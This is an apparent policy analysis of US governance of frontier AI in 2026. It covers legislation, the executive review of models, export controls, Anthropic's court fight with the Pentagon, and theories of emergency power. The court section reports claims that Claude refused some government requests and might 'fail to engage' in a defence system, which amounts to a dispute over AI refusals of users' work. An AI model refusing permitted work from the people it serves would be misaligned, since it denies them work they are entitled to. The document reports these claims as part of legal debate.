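Courts can issue a first order in days. On 15 June 1971 the Nixon administration asked a judge to stop the *New York Times* publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper 15 days later. The day after Trump signed his ban on travellers from seven countries in January 2017, a federal judge in Brooklyn halted deportations under it. The Supreme Court decided *Youngstown* within two months of the steel seizure. In 2026 a judge issued a first ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department within weeks.

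Disputes over state AI laws have moved at a similar speed. After xAI sued, the pause in Colorado came within 18 days and the refusal in Minnesota within 39.

A court's first order only settles what happens while the case continues, and a final ruling can take years. But a company that faces serious harm from an invalid state law can ask a judge to suspend the law in the meantime, so advocates of speed have little reason to call courts too slow to help them. Quick courts are less useful to advocates of early standards, because a judge can stop an unlawful act but cannot write a testing regime for frontier models or order Congress to pass one.

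### Why the FRONTIER Act is not yet law

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered research funding, cybersecurity, schools and jobs as well as safety, so as a single bill it could have gone to eight House committees. They split it into 11 bills instead. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bills sent to the Science Committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process".

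The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the two introduced on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duty:

- Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks when it releases one, and must report serious safety incidents.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
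- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also let a licensed independent organisation assess their safety continuously.

In return, states could not impose new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targeted.

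Some of the delay since then is procedural. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte could not hope for a hearing until the House returned in November. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors must reintroduce it. A legislature could shorten these steps without giving up its power to decide.

The drafting itself was fast. The sponsors turned their discussion draft into a bill in seven weeks and improved it in that time. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the Canary Institute's website, credits them with closing a gap that would have exempted a developer with plenty of capital but no revenue. They also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours.

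Disagreement is a larger obstacle. On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove preemption from the draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, is quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* as saying that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Technology companies want a single rule for the whole country. A president could settle this dispute faster by decree, but only by overruling one side.

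Lobbying also causes delay. Doug Fiefia's AI safety bill in Utah, HB 286, cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) concludes that the White House helped to stop it, though Utah's senators may have had other objections. An administration that helps to defeat AI laws has a weak case for acting alone on the grounds that legislatures have passed too few of them.

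In the opinion piece *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (2026), Laura MacCleery, a policy director at the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS, rejects the pacing problem as an explanation and blames decades of political spending by industry. She writes that more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken Colorado's AI Act. Lobbyists don't always win. The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed Connecticut's SB 5 at its committee hearing and then asked Governor Lamont to veto it, but he signed it. But if MacCleery is right about the cause, moving the decision to a president would not solve the problem, because companies can lobby a president as well.

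Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models avoided a vote in Congress, but disagreement still delayed it. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that he nearly issued it in May, but the administration withdrew it over concerns that it would block innovation and weaken American competitiveness. The final version shortened the government's pre-release access to models from 90 days to 30. The public had less opportunity to see this bargaining than it would have had in Congress.

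The three causes can be hard to separate. For example, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a procedural rule can turn a minority's disagreement into a long delay. Lobbyists sometimes have a good argument that legislators ought to hear. But only procedure is a matter of speed. When a majority has considered a bill and doesn't want it, a bypass replaces the legislature's decision rather than speeding it up.

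### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

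The result quickly affected the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that replaced the bill's ban on state rules with floor preemption, which would let stronger state laws survive. Lau and colleagues note that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build its successors. By the end of the month, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text. She may go ahead without him.

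Floor preemption answers the state legislators' main objection, but somebody would have to decide which state laws were "more protective" than the federal one. That would be difficult if a state required stricter audits but allowed more time to report an incident. If the bill left the decision to the courts, the dispute over state laws would continue there. The technology companies might also have less reason to support the bill, because they would still face different rules in different states.

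Democrats disagree on what to pass. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with them, and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Democratic leaders had also not settled who would handle AI. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority.

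Trump can also veto any bill Congress passes. If every Democrat votes for a bill, the party still needs at least four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Keith reported that Fiefia and Alan Butler of EPIC told a panel on 1 December that they did not expect a comprehensive law within a year. Matt Schruers, who speaks for the technology companies, expected some federal action but doubted how comprehensive it would be.

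The elections therefore made a federal law with strong protections more likely to pass the House, but not necessarily sooner. If Hinton is right about the time left, Congress may well miss his deadline. The main cause would be political disagreement, since the bill already exists and Congress has passed much larger ones in under two weeks. States may move faster. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session.

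### Faster ways to make law

Legislatures can save time by delegating the details that change most often. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, and would let the official raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation. The summary does not mention a power to lower it. The Canary Institute would prefer that the official be able to lower it, which makes sense if smaller models are becoming more dangerous.

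Delegation can be slow. In 2009, Congress's auditors studied 16 federal regulations and found that they had taken about four years on average to complete. The FRONTIER Act sets a much shorter deadline but, according to the Canary Institute, provides no money for the new office. The Under Secretary would also have no fixed term and would not need Senate confirmation. The institute adds that a June 2026 Supreme Court decision ended the legal protections that had kept presidents from dismissing agency officials at will. Delegating to an agency therefore gives the president more power than it once did.

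A sunset clause can make agreement easier because opponents know that the law will expire unless the legislature renews it. Under the June draft, both sides of the bargain, the audit and transparency duties and the freeze on state laws, would have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Trahan's summary of the July bill lists no such limit. A sunset clause also creates a risk that a useful law will expire by accident. A 2015 statute that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, during a government shutdown, despite broad support in both parties.

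Congress can also set itself a deadline for voting. Under the Trade Act of 1974, both chambers had to vote on certain trade agreements within 90 working days and could not amend them. Congress could treat updates to an AI statute the same way, with an expert body proposing a package and legislators accepting or rejecting it by a fixed date. Legislators could not then remove a bad provision from a good package. A deadline also cannot force a decision that the majority wants to avoid. In April 2008 the House suspended the deadline for a trade agreement with Colombia, and Congress did not approve the agreement until 2011.

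Congress can write a law so that courts review it quickly. When it required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban, it sent any challenge straight to a federal appeals court. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, less than nine months after President Biden signed it and only a week after hearing the arguments. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote that, with so little time, "I cannot profess the kind of certainty I would like to have". Lower courts must follow a Supreme Court ruling even if the justices got it wrong because they were rushed.

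Congress can authorise emergency action in advance for dangers that cannot wait for the usual process. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a rapid hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

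An executive with this power could act within hours and still act under a statute. The main problem is that the Secretary may not learn of a danger. Only the independent organisations that check the largest developers would have a duty to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, and the Canary Institute estimates that there are about five such developers. A court might also have little time to review a provisional order before it expired, since even the first ruling in the Minnesota case took 39 days. Fathom would like the government to have milder powers too, so that it could make a company fix a weakness before a catastrophe was close.

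Fast drafting remains a risk with all these methods. In June 2018 California's legislators wrote and passed a major consumer privacy law in a week because a campaigner had promised to withdraw a stricter ballot measure if they met the deadline. They had to start correcting the law within three months, but they had set it to take effect in 2020, so they could fix many of the mistakes before companies had to comply.

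Such a delay would not protect the public if Congress removed state laws immediately and introduced their federal replacements later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns of this gap, because the tests and qualified assessors that federal oversight needs do not exist yet. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the FRONTIER Act, asked its sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready, according to a release republished by Capitol Releases. The Canary Institute found that the July bill's ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down the federal transparency duties. Congress could prevent both problems with a clause that preempts state laws only while the federal duties are in force.

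## Executive control of AI models without a new statute

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous AI model, but Congress has not passed it. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted frontier models without it and tried to cut one developer off from government work. It relied on export law, the government's power as a customer and the companies' voluntary agreement. These actions test the fourth premise as it applies to governments, that an executive can act in time and well enough. They leave little doubt that an executive can act quickly, but more doubt about its judgement.

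### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. He had postponed the broader May version, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design a review of models with advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Officials measure these capabilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

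A developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", which get the model early to strengthen important systems against attack. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* places the 30 days before a model's public release. In the order itself, they come before the model's release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer.

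All of this is voluntary. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. But that clause doesn't restrict officials' powers under other laws. Another clause says that no one has a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that thought officials had held its model too long, or had favoured a rival's customers as trusted partners, could not sue them for breaking the order.

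The Business Software Alliance, an industry trade group, had reason to like this arrangement because its members kept the legal right to refuse. TechTarget quotes the group's head, Victoria Espinel, welcoming the "voluntary and phased approach".

### What outsiders know about the review

The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal website Lawfare. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

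Most of what outsiders know about how the process works comes from accounts of its first two months. On 5 August, De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the process had so far worked informally, without published criteria or fixed timelines. The table compares her account with the order.

| Question | What the order says | What De Mooy reports |
|---|---|---|
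| Which models are covered? | The NSA director sets a threshold from a classified benchmark | Officials have published no threshold, so a developer cannot predict whether they will review its model |
| How long does review last? | Up to 30 days | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a restricted two-week release; nobody has defined when the period starts or what justifies an extension |
| Who gets early access? | Partners chosen by developers and the government | Roughly 100 organisations, with no published criteria |
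| What does the public learn? | The order requires no public report | The administration reportedly told its main AI testing centre to stop publishing assessments |

The testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. Its reports would have been a simple way to tell the public what reviewers found without revealing their methods.

Secrecy also affects developers that have not yet dealt with the government. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* advises companies whose models have significant cyber capabilities to expect that they will need to ask officials whether the framework covers them. A company may therefore have to enter the voluntary process to find out whether it applies to them.

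### The export controls of June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration imposed mandatory restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export control law. The restrictions lasted from 12 to 30 June, and De Mooy describes the result as a nineteen-day shutdown of the company's frontier models.

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress authorized the president to control exports of goods, software and technology to protect national security and serve foreign policy. The Commerce Department does most of this work. It can publish a general rule, or it can write to a single company and require a licence for a particular product. "Export" also includes releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States, so a developer that cannot check every user's nationality may have to switch a model off for everybody. This may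 be why an export order affected Anthropic's customers generally.

The Act less clearly covers ordinary use of a chatbot. Anthropic's customers send questions over the internet and receive answers, but never the model's weights. In advisory opinions since 2009, the Commerce Department has generally treated access to computing over the internet as a service, which is not in itself an export. Controls on the weights would fit the statute easily, but controls on answers would require either a broader reading of it or a finding that the answers themselves contained controlled technology.

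Users had no warning. De Mooy writes that every customer discovered that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier, with no published criteria and no defined way to restore service. Universities, hospitals and banks now build systems on models like these, so a shutdown can interrupt work that has nothing to do with national security. Without published criteria, outsiders also had no standard against which to check the government's reasons for imposing or lifting the restriction.

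Anthropic would also have had trouble getting a court to check them. Congress exempted the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge an agency for acting unreasonably or without proper procedure. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or plainly goes beyond the 2018 Act. But the restriction ended after 19 days, and even a fast court might only just have reached a first ruling by then.

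### Whether the review is still voluntary

The June restriction changed what developers risk by refusing a review. De Mooy writes that the process had no legal basis "beyond the government applying pressure", and that the companies probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

A developer could have reason to accept a short review even if it thought a shutdown unlikely. Nobody outside the companies knows the real costs, but suppose a day of shutdown costs a developer five times as much as a day's delay before release, because customers already depend on the model. A 19-day shutdown then costs as much as a 95-day delay. Waiting the full 30 days is cheaper than refusing if refusal raises the chance of such a shutdown by more than 30/95, or about 32 percentage points. For a two-week wait, the threshold is about 15 points.

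This does not by itself make the review a bypass. Governments often negotiate with companies they could regulate, and a company may sensibly agree to avoid a lawful outcome that would be worse for it. The test from *NRA v. Vullo* is whether an official uses a threat to get something they could not lawfully order. Officials are using delegated power if they restrict a model because exporting it is dangerous, but if they threaten to restrict it because its developer declined a review, they are using export law to enforce a requirement Congress never passed.

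De Mooy presents the pressure as a likely calculation by the companies rather than a documented threat. But the companies had all seen how Trump responded when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February. He threatened on social media to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic cooperate while the government moved to other suppliers.

### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

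The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had long been a satisfied customer of Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies have used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin describes this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

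In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove its limits on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons where a mistake could be grave. It also worried that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

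The government's best argument is that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how the country fights, as the America First Policy Institute maintains in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. The think tank also argues that a supplier that can withhold or set conditions on access to critical technology creates a risk, even if it intends no sabotage. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

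This is a strong reason not to buy Claude, but a weaker one for what the administration did next. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

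The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. His department completed the formal designation on 3 March, under two statutes.

### Two statutes and two rulings

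Anthropic went to court on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because Congress requires challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) to go directly to a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Lin, a trial judge in California, heard the challenges to everything else, including the designation under an older provision, Section 3252.

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation in April and upheld it two to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the appeals court read the 2018 Act, and MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* covers its treatment of the constitutional claims.

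| Issue | Judge Lin, on Section 3252 and the public orders | D.C. Circuit, on FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Covert acts such as sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract | "Manipulating" how a product works, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public | The department excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term |
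| Fair procedure | The government had to hear Anthropic first, as it had shown no urgency | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Much of the split comes from differences in the statutes' wording. Congress wrote Section 3252 in 2010 with hostile suppliers in mind. The 2018 Act covers a risk from any person, and Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, concluded that it concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of motive. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task.

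Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security. She thought Congress had meant to protect the government from dangers such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Her objection is strong because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. But the majority was applying broad language that Congress chose and could narrow.

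The courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin found that the limits in Anthropic's military terms were only contractual, since the company could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". His evidence included Claude's refusal of some requests from government users. The one such incident in Lin's record occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve it.

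Neither ruling has ended the dispute. The department still bans Claude in its own systems and in contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create legal risk for contractors that use Claude.

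### How well the department decided

The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk, so the department's decision was at least defensible in substance. The way the department reached it looks much worse in the record that Lin examined.

The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth had announced the decision. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead, while negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access or remotely change a model once the department has installed it. The government later dropped the claim.

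The statute also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. His letters to six committees contained no such discussion. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

The department could have avoided its main technical mistake by showing Anthropic the memorandum and waiting a few days for a reply. It had no evident need to hurry, since it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. The mistake matters for the fourth premise because the Pentagon has plenty of technical experts and had worked with Claude for more than a year, yet that did not guarantee that the officials making the decision would use this expertise.

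More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with worries about the hasty measures, which the company estimated could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Trade groups told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior finding or process.

### What the courts could review

The judges could ask whether a statute covered Anthropic's conduct, whether officials had followed the required steps, whether their reasons had support, and whether they had violated the company's constitutional rights. The judges did not decide whether Claude should guide weapons or whether "all lawful uses" is a wise policy. Lin stressed that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes.

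Judges also give the executive considerable room in wartime. In April, during the conflict with Iran, the D.C. Circuit refused to intervene before a full hearing, after weighing a "contained risk of financial harm" to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains vital AI (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). The delay favoured the government, because the ban applied while the court took more than five months to decide.

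Presidents are harder to challenge in court than agencies. Anthropic cited *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to drop a supplier. Lin rejected the claim because the company had mentioned the relevant contracting statutes only in passing. Also, under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a claim that a president exceeded a statute does not automatically raise a constitutional question. Lin did not have to place the order in any of Justice Jackson's categories of presidential power. She relied instead on free speech and fair procedure to stop agencies from carrying out the order.

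Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic was the clearest bypass in the dispute. The government conceded that no statute authorised it and did not try to defend it in court. The ban stood for 27 days before Lin suspended it, and in that time law firms warned contractors that they might be better off reconsidering their ties with the company. In making the FASCSA designation, however, Hegseth was using power that Congress had delegated, unless the full court or the Supreme Court reverses the ruling.

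Courts could review the designation because its statutes require written findings and notice to the supplier, but the review of models before release involves neither. If a developer agrees to hold back a model after a telephone call from an official, a judge may have no formal decision to examine and no stated reasons to assess. This makes the least formal of these methods the hardest to challenge, even though the administration describes it as the mildest.

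### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth's other threat raised the possibility of a stronger power. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure that the military could get what it needed from private industry. Three of its powers could matter for AI:

- The president can require a company to accept government orders that are necessary for national defence and to fill them before its other orders.
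- The president can demand information from companies and inspect their records and property. President Biden relied on this power for the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110.
- The president can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies, with some protection from antitrust law.

The power over orders might have let the Pentagon put its orders for Claude ahead of other customers', but it probably could not have removed Anthropic's limits. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject such an order if it does not supply the item requested or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were regular terms and that a Claude retrained without safeguards was a product it did not make. The government would have replied that it wanted the same model with fewer conditions. No court decided the question, because Hegseth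 chose the designation instead.

The Act is an even worse fit for compulsory review before release. Its power over orders exists to get products to the government, whereas a review would keep a product from everyone else. Congress also barred presidents from using that power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, unless they find that it is scarce, essential to national defence and otherwise unobtainable without serious disruption. Scarcity would be hard to show for a model, because a developer can serve another copy whenever it has the computers to run it. A review would hold a model back because it is dangerous, a problem this part of the Act does not address.

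The power to demand information is more promising. A president could probably use it to require test results and might be able to justify an inspection of the model itself. Critics of Biden's order thought that even its reporting requirement stretched a law about wartime supply. An official who learned from the reports that a model was dangerous would still need another law to stop its release.

The threat was also contradictory, as Lin pointed out. To use the Act, Hegseth would have had to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, but three days later he called it a national security risk.

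### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate the administration's work on AI. The announcement came five days after the White House Accord. The force is separate from the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force.

Coordination within the government could help. In the first half of the year, different parts of the government called Anthropic a security risk, negotiated with it, and discussed using its Mythos model to find weaknesses in software. A single official trusted by the president might have noticed that these policies were inconsistent.

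The new body, however, has no power of its own over companies. Congress created Clayton's office in 2004 to direct the intelligence agencies, not to regulate businesses. He can gather information, settle disputes between agencies and talk to developers, but only a department with statutory authority, such as Commerce with its export controls, can take binding action. Companies that join the dialogue Clayton wants will know what powers the rest of the government holds, particularly after an official on the task force threatened companies that do not "cooperate".

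Putting an intelligence chief in charge also has a drawback, because his agencies are good at judging secret threats but not used to explaining themselves to the public. Other bodies could compensate by publishing their decisions, but the main framework they would apply is secret.

### The case for discretion and its limits

Officials have good reasons to want some freedom of action. A public benchmark for cyberattacks could show attackers what to look for, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. The NSA knows of software weaknesses that few people outside government know about. A threshold based on what a model can do is better targeted than the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which is based on training computation. The executive set up its review in about two months, faster than any legislature has passed a comparable law.

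De Mooy considers review before release reasonable in principle and agrees that some technical details should stay classified. But she objects that officials can publish their rules and still keep their methods secret. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key length or computer speed that triggered a control, so companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified.

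She proposes an unclassified description of the abilities that trigger a review, a fixed maximum period for the review, and release by default when that period ends. Officials who wanted to restrict a model for longer would have to name the law that allowed it. A developer would get written reasons, with only the necessary secrets removed, and could appeal to another authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. An attacker could not learn how to break into a computer from any of this.

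The Cato Institute complains that nobody has said who judges compliance with the Accord or what counts as a failure. The same complaint applies to the secret framework. Without published rules, a company cannot easily tell a security concern from a political one, and officials who act in good faith cannot show that they treated Anthropic as they would have treated a company the president liked.

The government can also easily claim secrecy where it isn't needed. In California, it argued that Section 3252 lets it limit what it discloses about a designation. Lin replied that the government had produced no evidence that sensitive information stopped it from notifying Anthropic, and that it had filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

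The argument from speed is harder to answer, because written reasons and appeals take time. But in urgent cases, they can come after the order. Under the FRONTIER Act's suspension power, the hearing would follow the order, though the Secretary of Commerce would have to show an imminent risk of catastrophe. Officials did not have to meet that standard before restricting Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

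## When an emergency justifies exceptional powers

An emergency power is authority to act outside ordinary procedure for as long as a serious threat lasts. People who say that the AI race leaves no time for a vote are in effect claiming such a power. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about when the claim is sound. Most accept that a government must sometimes act first and explain later, but they disagree about who decides that an emergency exists, who can end it, and what should happen to officials who were wrong.

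### Acting without a law

The classic defence of acting without a law is chapter 14 of John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke, an English philosopher, thought a ruler needed "prerogative", a power to act for the public good without the law's direction "and sometimes even against it". He argued that a legislature does not always sit and is usually too large to act quickly, that nobody can foresee every accident, and that applying a law rigidly can do harm. For example, the law forbids pulling down an innocent man's house, but a ruler may have to do so to stop a fire spreading from the house next door.

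Defenders of executive action on AI could quote all of this, but Locke added a limit that weakens their case. Where the law doesn't cover a situation, the ruler may use his discretion only until the legislature "can conveniently be assembled". Congress was in session when the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. American courts also allow the executive less discretion than Locke did. In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

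One objection is that a power a good ruler uses well will pass to a bad one. Locke raised this himself, citing a saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty, because their successors treat what they did as precedent. He replied that the people may define the power by law once a ruler misuses it, and that this takes away nothing the ruler had a right to. The reply is weaker while the misuse continues. If the ruler also decides when the legislature meets, Locke saw no judge on earth between ruler and legislature, and the people could only "appeal to heaven", by which he meant resistance.

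Oren Gross, a law professor, built on Locke after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) proposes that an official who believes only an illegal act can prevent a disaster should break the law openly and ask the public to approve the act afterwards. If the public refuses, the official may be prosecuted or have to pay damages. President Lincoln did something similar in 1861, when he enlarged the army and navy without authority and told Congress he trusted it to ratify his actions. Congress did so that August.

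The advantage is that judges do not have to stretch the law to excuse what the official did. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Justice Jackson warned in dissent that the principle would lie around "like a loaded weapon," available to any official who could plausibly claim an urgent need.

Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, objects that officials who treat lawlessness as a virtue during a panic may stir up more panic and stay lawless. Gross answers that officials who cannot be sure of forgiveness take a personal risk, which gives them a reason to break the law only when the danger is real. That risk has shrunk for American presidents since *Trump v. United States* (2024), in which the Supreme Court gave former presidents at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for their official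 acts. The Trump administration has not followed Gross's method on AI. It conceded only after Anthropic sued that Hegseth's ban on business with the company had no legal basis.

### Deference to the executive

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, would rather have legislators and judges step back than have officials break the law. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule 2003) defends the view that constitutional rules should relax during an emergency. *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11* (Posner 2013) gives the reasons for deferring to the executive. The executive is a hierarchy with trained security staff, so it can act decisively and keep secrets, while Congress and the courts work in the open and lack the expertise. Posner adds that elections discourage abuse, because voters can see whether terrorists have killed people even if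 the president hides how he fights terrorism.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes objected that people in an emergency often do better by following rules. He described two nurses preparing a blood transfusion for his badly injured daughter. One read the blood type from the bag while the other read it from her chart, and then they swapped and repeated the check. This delayed urgent treatment, but hospitals require it because giving a patient the wrong blood is a common and serious mistake. Posner replied that such rules work for recurring situations, where experience shows which mistakes to guard against. He argued that an unprecedented emergency calls for judgement, and that even doctors depart from a protocol when it plainly doesn't fit.

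Posner is right that nobody can write a protocol for every AI disaster. But many steps in a response recur from one disaster to the next, such as confirming which model is responsible and asking its developer whether a technical claim is true. The Pentagon skipped that last step before it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

His point about elections also applies better to terrorism than to an AI race, because voters can see whether an attack has happened but not whether suspending a state law kept the United States ahead of China. A president can therefore claim success whatever the suspension achieved.

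Courts need not defer to officials on whether an emergency exists. *Holmes on Emergencies* reconstructs the view of Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who treated the existence and the end of an emergency as questions of fact. On this view, judges should give weight to what officials tell them but decide for themselves. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, proposes that courts stop deferring to officials when there is reason to believe they have lied about an emergency or grossly exaggerated it.

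### Setting the limits beforehand

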